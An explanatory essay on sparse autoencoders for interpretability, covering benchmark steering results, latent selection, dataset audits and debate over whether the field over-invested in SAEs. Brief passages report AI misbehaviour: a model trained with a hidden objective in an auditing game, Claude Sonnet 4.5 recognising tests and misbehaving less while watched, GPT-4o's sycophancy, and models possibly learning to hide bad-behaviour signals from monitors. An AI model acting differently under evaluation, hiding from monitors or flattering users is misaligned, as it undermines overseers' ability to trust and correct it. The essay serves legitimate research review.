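Anthropic didn't compare Golden Gate Claude with prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering with latents against prompting and other methods in *AxBench*, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. Some of the competing methods need labelled examples, so the team generated 144 per concept for less than one cent.

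For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), whether it followed the user's instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A rating of 0 on any of the three makes the whole score 0, so a method gains nothing by repeating the concept and ignoring the question. The benchmark also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text. These are the average results for some of the methods:

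| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. It takes almost no computation, yet it beat the SAE latents at both tasks. Prompting was the best way to steer, particularly in the larger model, where it scored about 1.07.

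The table also shows that methods that detect a concept well do not always steer well with it. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE latents. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a latent for each concept, instead of relying on Neuronpedia's labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering did not improve. Much of the SAEs' weakness in detection therefore came from poor labels, as the team partly acknowledges. Even then, the latents only did about as well as a classifier that counts words, which scored 0.914.

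### Choosing better latents

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that many latents in such tests were never suitable for steering. They distinguish latents that mainly recognise something in the input from latents that mainly affect the output. One latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 responds strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it doesn't make the model write about anything primary, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a latent for hair in a later layer produces a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

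Arad and colleagues find useful latents by amplifying each one on a neutral prompt and measuring how much more likely its characteristic tokens become. This takes one run of the model per latent and needs no labelled data. Latents that respond clearly to the input seldom have a clear effect on the output, and the two types tend to occur in different layers.

On AxBench, the SAE latents that passed Arad and colleagues' strictest filter scored 0.546 and 0.470 in the two layers of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA. This is a large improvement on the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench reported for SAEs, but the filter explains only part of it, since Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 without any filter. Their filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose latents failed the test, while the other methods were scored on all 500. The filter doesn't help someone who needs to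 steer towards one of the omitted concepts.

In a more recent reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents that were active on posts with that tag and inactive on others, and kept the 50 best matches per site. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about the same as AxBench reported for LoRA.

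According to the subtitle, SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but the comparison isn't like for like. The figures for LoRA and the other trained methods come from AxBench's concepts, while the SAEs steered towards tags, which may be easier. Prompting, which Jørgensen and Hansen did run on the tags, scored higher there than on AxBench's concepts and still beat the SAEs. The matching process also requires labelled posts, which removes one of the main attractions of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and recommend it less for products than for research, where it can be used to check a latent's label.

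### Readable latents and useful latents

Researchers often assume that an SAE with more understandable latents will also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability using an automatic test of its latents' labels, and its steering using AxBench's procedure.

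The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's rank coefficient of about 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. If we ignore ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and disappeared for those with several hundred active latents per token.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores by 52.5 per cent on average compared with Arad and colleagues' filter. Among the selected latents, the correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to about zero. The correlation may be weak partly because of how interpretability was scored, since a similar score hardly distinguishes trained models from random ones. In any case, researchers can't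 rely on the latents with the clearest labels for steering.

Ranking latents by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour doesn't reliably find the best ones for steering either, according to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). Latents that point in much the same direction as a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, including some that the ranking misses. Feature splitting could explain this.

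### Finding faults in datasets

The more encouraging results, such as the question-mark latent, come from tasks where the researcher doesn't know in advance what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found other examples and also checked whether a baseline could have found the same things, which most studies of this kind don't do.

One comparison used CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A sparse autoencoder latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and when the researchers read those sentences, many were ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict contradicted 25 per cent of the labels. But logistic regression on the raw activations had picked out many of the same labelling errors.

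The latent's one advantage was on the sentences with wrong labels, where it agreed with the language models' verdict more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on sentences with correct labels. It probably followed the given labels less closely, which helps only when the labels are wrong.

The other dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that mainly responds to full stops separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

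The baseline was therefore fair, and it matched the SAE in both cases, but the SAE was easier to use because Neuronpedia already had pages for its latents. A probe also gives only one direction, so its strongest examples may reveal only the most important pattern. The fault might be a less important pattern, which an SAE could show as a separate latent further down its list.

### Hypotheses, audits and investigations

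SAEs can also suggest hypotheses about a collection of texts, such as what makes some headlines more popular than others. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes one such method, by Movva and colleagues. An SAE first turns a numerical summary of each text into a list of latents. A statistical model then picks the few latents that best predict the outcome, such as popularity. Finally, a language model compares texts that activate each of these latents with texts that don't, and describes the difference.

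Movva and colleagues compared this method with ones in which language models propose the hypotheses, and reported better results at a lower cost. This is one of the stronger cases for SAEs, but it concerns their use as a tool for analysing text, which doesn't require the SAE to reveal anything about how a language model works.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar idea to the answers of chat models. One of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 asks users for additional context more often than GPT-5 does. Anyone can check this by counting these requests, so it doesn't matter much whether the latent behind the hypothesis is a real feature. A fair baseline is to give a language model both sets of answers and ask how they differ.

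The best-known test on a model itself is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams that didn't know the objective tried to discover it. Three succeeded, and SAEs were among the methods they used. Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which finds passages of training data by their meaning and requires no access to the model's activations, had proved a good baseline. He concluded that understanding the training data without interpretability was easier than he had realised. The game shows that SAEs can help with an audit when the auditors have the training data, but not that they are necessary.

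Developers also use SAEs to investigate their own models. Anthropic, for example, found that suppressing security-risk latents made Claude Mythos Preview more aggressive. The investigation did not compare SAEs with other methods. A direction calculated from labelled examples of risky actions might have led to the same finding, but only if someone had already thought to look for security risks.

### Known and unknown concepts

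*Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, offers a way to reconcile these results. SAEs may be worse than other methods for probing and steering, where the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect or amplify it, but still be powerful tools for hypothesis generation, where the goal is to find new concepts. The paper suggests using them to find, for example, unexpected concepts that bias a model's decisions or predict patients' health.

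This division is to be expected, because a researcher who knows the concept can usually collect labelled examples and use a method that learns that concept directly from them. An SAE is trained without labels, so it often divides things up differently from how the researcher would. This is not a disadvantage when there is nothing to label yet. In the discussion of DeepMind's results, one reply to Marks compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which group data without being given the groups. They are good for a first look, but have odd gaps and boundaries.

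The negative results fit this account well. The positive results support it less firmly, because simpler methods also did well in several of them, including the two faulty datasets and the auditing game. SAEs have their best record in discovery, but showing that they are better than the alternatives there also requires baselines.

Marks thinks the division leaves out the most valuable case, in which researchers can name a problem but can't isolate it with data. He attributes about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and more than that to this case. For example, researchers may want to know whether a model tells people what it believes or what it expects them to believe. If the two answers are the same on every example that people can label, no probe trained on those labels can distinguish between them.

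Marks's own example is a classifier trained on short biographies, which had learned to rely on gender. He and his colleagues looked through the latents that the classifier used and removed those related to gender, without any data that separated gender from the property they wanted to predict. A simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later did well on the same task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the technique would work on a harder one. He still believes that few other methods could even attempt it without such data. Another participant doubted that researchers would often lack the data if they put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

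## Did the field invest too much in sparse autoencoders?

A field over-invests in a method when it spends more effort on it than people had good reason to at the time, whether or not the method works out. Suppose a project has a one in ten chance of being worth 20 ordinary projects and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is twice that of an ordinary project, so it is a reasonable choice even though it will probably fail. But if a quick, easy test could have shown early on that the project was failing, researchers who skip the test and keep working on the project have over-invested, even if their original choice was sound.

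Nobody seems to have added up the resources the field put into SAEs or the results it got from them. The debate rests mainly on researchers' retrospective accounts of their own decisions, and they often have a stake in the answer. One of the few figures for resources comes from Neel Nanda, who said in an interview recorded in July 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast that his team's SAEs for Gemma 2 alone took 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computation as training GPT-3.

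### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was making SAE research a lower priority and would explore other areas, at least in the short term. SAE probes had just performed worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests, but the team did not consider this result enough to justify the change by itself. Other groups had reported similar failures in steering and in unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model). Most of the successes that included a clear baseline came from tasks the team considered niche or contrived. SAEs also had a growing list of known faults, such as absorption. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

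The team thought the best justification for the large investment in SAEs had been the hope that they would transform the rest of interpretability. Now that this seemed less likely, they speculated that the community was "somewhat over invested". This is a judgement about how many people should work on SAEs given what the team had just learned. It doesn't imply that the earlier investment was a mistake given what was known then.

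Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help explore mysterious failures in models, and they found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws in SAEs from fixable ones. They wanted SAE researchers to spend less time on small improvements in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on why SAEs fail at practical tasks and how to train acceptable ones with less compute.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* judged the team's past work more severely, admitting to "significant tactical errors" in its SAE research of 2024. The team had hoped that SAEs would give an interpretable representation of any activation, and had measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. But nobody knew how a somewhat lower reconstruction error would affect what SAEs could do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,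 a talk given the same week, Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, but learned more once the team tried SAEs on specific tasks. In those tasks, SAEs helped to find unknown concepts but did worse than simple methods on known ones.

This is the best evidence of over-investment in the strict sense, because the missing test, a comparison with linear probes, was easy to run and already possible in 2023. But it is one team's account in hindsight. The early work also showed that the method still worked on the largest models, which nobody had known. And the team was questioning the method before 2025. Nanda's invited talk at a 2024 conference workshop, *Sparse Autoencoders – Assessing the evidence*, covered its biggest problems.

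Google DeepMind's main example of a better approach involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to zero because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. It then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind says it would certainly have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make such steering easier, yet they did not beat a direction from a single pair of prompts. The direction may also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8 per cent. The DeepMind team doubts this but thinks it is important to check.

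### Which hopes failed?

After an exchange about DeepMind's results, Marks concluded that people had wanted different things from SAEs. Many, perhaps most, had seen them as a step towards "enumerative safety", the plan to list a model's features so completely that researchers could rule out dangerous behaviour. He agreed that these people had good reason to be disappointed, but he had never relied on a complete list himself. He thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful. He was content to treat SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms.

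Marks argues that the failed probes count against interpretability in general, not just SAEs. If a method that involves no interpretability does a task equally well, he says, the task didn't need interpretability. He includes most linear probes among such methods, since people can use a classifier without understanding the direction it relies on. If he is right, moving researchers from SAEs to another interpretability method would solve only part of the problem.

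Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a much broader case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. The essay responds partly to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for more work on interpretability and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody predicts by tracking each molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Compressing the model by a factor of about a billion would have to leave out rare cases, where risks often arise.

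Hendrycks and Hiscott also list earlier methods that disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that the maps hardly changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. Heap and colleagues found something similar for the label scores of SAE latents. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent". They want to scale it down in favour of representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty.

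Their compression argument works well against the hope of explaining a whole model briefly, but it is weaker against SAEs as a tool, because researchers usually want to explain one behaviour at a time. Hendrycks also helped develop representation engineering, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternatives. Someone who looks for an honesty direction has already decided that honesty matters, whereas the best argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

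In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), a Stanford professor and co-author of AxBench, defends the field but concedes that its weakest point is the lack, so far, of a success story in AI safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without analysing the model's internals. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour for now and invest in interpretability for the long term. In *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes on a song that makes fun of sparse coding, he adds that interpretability researchers worry more about their methods and minor setbacks than researchers in any other area of AI. Their readiness to criticise their own field may make it look worse than others.

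### What the investment produced

agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls the backlash an overcorrection. The post's author, an interpretability researcher, paid little attention to SAEs at the height of the excitement and never found them useful in their own research. They admit that SAEs still explain only about 80 per cent of the variance, but argue that a good share of latents are interpretable and that the study by Heap and colleagues mostly reflects poor automatic labelling. They consider SAEs the best attempt so far to find a model's concepts, which they regard as the only way to fully understand it. This last argument depends on models having a definite set of concepts to find.

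The defence is stronger when it can point to what grew out of SAEs. An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computes them. A transcoder applies the same recipe to a computation. If x is the input to an MLP block and MLP(x) is its output, then

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

y = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖MLP(x) − y‖² + λ Σ f_i

An SAE is trained to reproduce its input, whereas a transcoder is trained to predict the block's output. Each transcoder latent reads from one direction and writes to another, so researchers can treat it as a small step in the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can write to its own layer and all later ones.

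Anthropic's circuit tracing, introduced in March 2025, replaces a model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder and works out which latents influence which others on a particular prompt. If a latent has the value 3, and the direction it writes to has a dot product of 0.5 with the direction a later latent reads, it directly adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the later latent's input. Repeating this calculation for all the active latents gives a huge graph, which the researchers prune to the most important connections. The graph also includes error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. If an error node strongly affects the answer, the transcoder has missed something important.

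Google DeepMind credits cross-layer transcoders with the discovery of implicit planning in a language model, and SAEs with the finding that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. Both are real discoveries, made without labelled examples. But the DeepMind team thinks transcoders have much the same strengths and weaknesses as SAEs. In the discussion of the team's March 2025 results, one researcher who had since moved away from mechanistic interpretability thought SAEs were still underperforming relative to the investment in them, even counting the new cross-layer transcoder results. Another researcher welcomed the circuit-tracing papers because their methods allow manual adjustments and no longer rely on the assumption that a dictionary reveals the model's true directions.

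Supporters also point out that SAEs can find concepts without labels, which few other methods could do. One participant in the same discussion called unsupervised learning "the only way to actually learn something new". In 2023 this was a good reason to try SAEs, since Cunningham and colleagues had found their latents easier to interpret than the directions from PCA and ICA, at least in early layers. It was less clear whether SAEs suggested better hypotheses than methods that use only a model's outputs and need no compute-intensive training beforehand.

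Negative results are also a normal and useful product of research. Researchers now have good evidence that they should try a probe before an SAE when they know what they are looking for. But that evidence justifies only the effort needed to get it, and a few small studies in early 2024 could have provided much of it.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's large dictionary for GPT-4, defended the original ambition of complete understanding a few days after DeepMind published its pragmatic programme. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), a statement of his personal view, he compares practical methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and complete understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects that if researchers know why a method works, it will keep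 working on future models, or at least give some warning before it fails.

Gao agrees with DeepMind that researchers need ways to check their progress, but he would measure understanding itself. One test is to write explanations of a model's features, use them to predict its activations, and see whether the model still performs well when run on the predictions. Another is to remove everything outside a supposed circuit. He writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room for progress, though it also shows how far away complete understanding is.

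Gao compares circuit sizes to show that the field is progressing. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. OpenAI's models in which most weights are zero need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI trained these models to be interpretable.

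Gao's plans include sparse weights, circuit tracing, weight decomposition and a variant of SAEs that also makes the connections between latents sparse. Ordinary SAEs are not central, so someone can share his ambition and still think the field put too much effort into them.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal is attainable, because no person could take in every detail of a large model. The commenter argues that being certain of even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If Gao only wants answers that are more reliable than today's, the commenter sees little difference between his programme and the pragmatic one. Another commenter replies that pragmatic methods are limited because using a signal of bad behaviour to correct a model also encourages the model to hide that signal, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

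This disagreement affects what counts as over-investment. Losing to a linear probe is a serious failure for a practical tool, but it is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs bring researchers closer to complete understanding. For someone who wants that understanding, absorption and the instability of latents are more worrying. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that comparisons with baselines favour work that improves a score over work that produces understanding. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may lead to the greatest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it. But the team thinks that too many researchers already prefer such work, and that even ambitious projects should prove themselves on specific tasks.

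### Was the superposition story to blame?

One explanation for over-investment is that an attractive story misled people. For this to be the case, it would have to be true that the superposition explainers were persuasive and left out important caveats, that people chose projects because of the explainers, and that those people would probably have chosen differently if they had been better informed.

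The first SAE researchers cited the 2022 toy models as their reason for trying the method, which is good evidence that the models persuaded specialists. The evidence that the popular explainers had a similar effect is weaker. At least one reader went straight from Alexander's essay to rebuilding a toy model, but that wasn't an SAE project.

Popular accounts left out caveats that Elhage et al. and Bricken et al. had stated in the original papers. The people who built the largest dictionaries knew these papers, and some had written them, so those omissions are a poor explanation for the companies' decisions.

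Nobody seems to have surveyed SAE researchers about why they chose their projects, so we have only the impressions of people in the field. agarriga attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers he mentored, and also mentions Golden Gate Claude. Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability attracts too many people relative to other alignment research, partly because it is "an enormous nerd snipe", a problem that technically minded people find hard to resist. He also mentioned its better teaching materials and low computing requirements, neither of which depends on a persuasive story. His comments were about mechanistic interpretability as a whole, so they don't explain why people within it chose SAEs.

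The priorities of leading companies probably mattered as well. In May 2023, *Interpretability Dreams* described Anthropic's focus on superposition and what might become possible if that work succeeded. A newcomer could reasonably conclude from this that superposition was important to work on, whether or not they found the pentagons in the toy models convincing.

The claim that better-informed people would have chosen differently has the weakest evidence, since some of the best-informed people chose SAEs. Nanda had trained his own in 2023 and still spent much of 2024 working on them. Comparisons with simpler methods changed his mind, but hardly any such comparisons existed when most of the explainers came out. The most useful warning would have been that nobody had checked whether SAEs could beat a linear probe. Casper was asking for such comparisons by May 2024, but most appeared only in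 2025.

The superposition story may have done more harm by influencing how researchers measured progress. Researchers who believe that activations are sums of a few features will naturally assume that an SAE with lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents has come closer to finding those features. DeepMind's team spent months improving this trade-off, although Conjecture had already found in 2022 that an SAE could reconstruct artificial data well with the wrong directions. The DeepMind team doesn't blame the superposition story for its choice of measure, and may have chosen that measure because it was easy to compute.

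### Where the effort stands in late 2026

The best available headcounts are rough estimates for 2025. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers worked on SAEs and related methods, including circuit tracing. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives 30 to 60 for the approach that DeepMind now favours. The underlying survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), warns that its compilers aren't specialists in most of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. Nanda put all of mechanistic interpretability at a couple of hundred people. If these figures are about right, sparse coding still accounted for between a quarter and half of the field in the year DeepMind made it a lower priority.

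Google DeepMind's interpretability team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and looks for a task on today's models that can show progress on it. The team tries simple methods, such as prompting, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, before more complicated ones. It accepts that this means giving up on fully reverse-engineering models. But the company hasn't abandoned SAEs. In December 2025, three weeks after setting out this programme, it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of dictionaries.

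Anthropic uses a mix of methods. It steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a simple difference between activations, but used SAE latents to investigate Claude Mythos Preview and published work on a new SAE variant in June 2026. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the company turned to verbalizable representations, which a model can put into words. Other recent tools have a language model describe activations directly. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that users of one such method, NLAs, can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model may make things up.

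Outside the three largest companies, Lee Sharkey's group has moved from SAEs to decomposing weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes in *Intentional Design* its plan to use interpretability to guide what models learn during training. Much less is public about funders, and there seems to be no breakdown of grants by interpretability method. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that grantmakers associated with Anthropic have supported mechanistic interpretability more out of enthusiasm than because of its results, but they give no figures.
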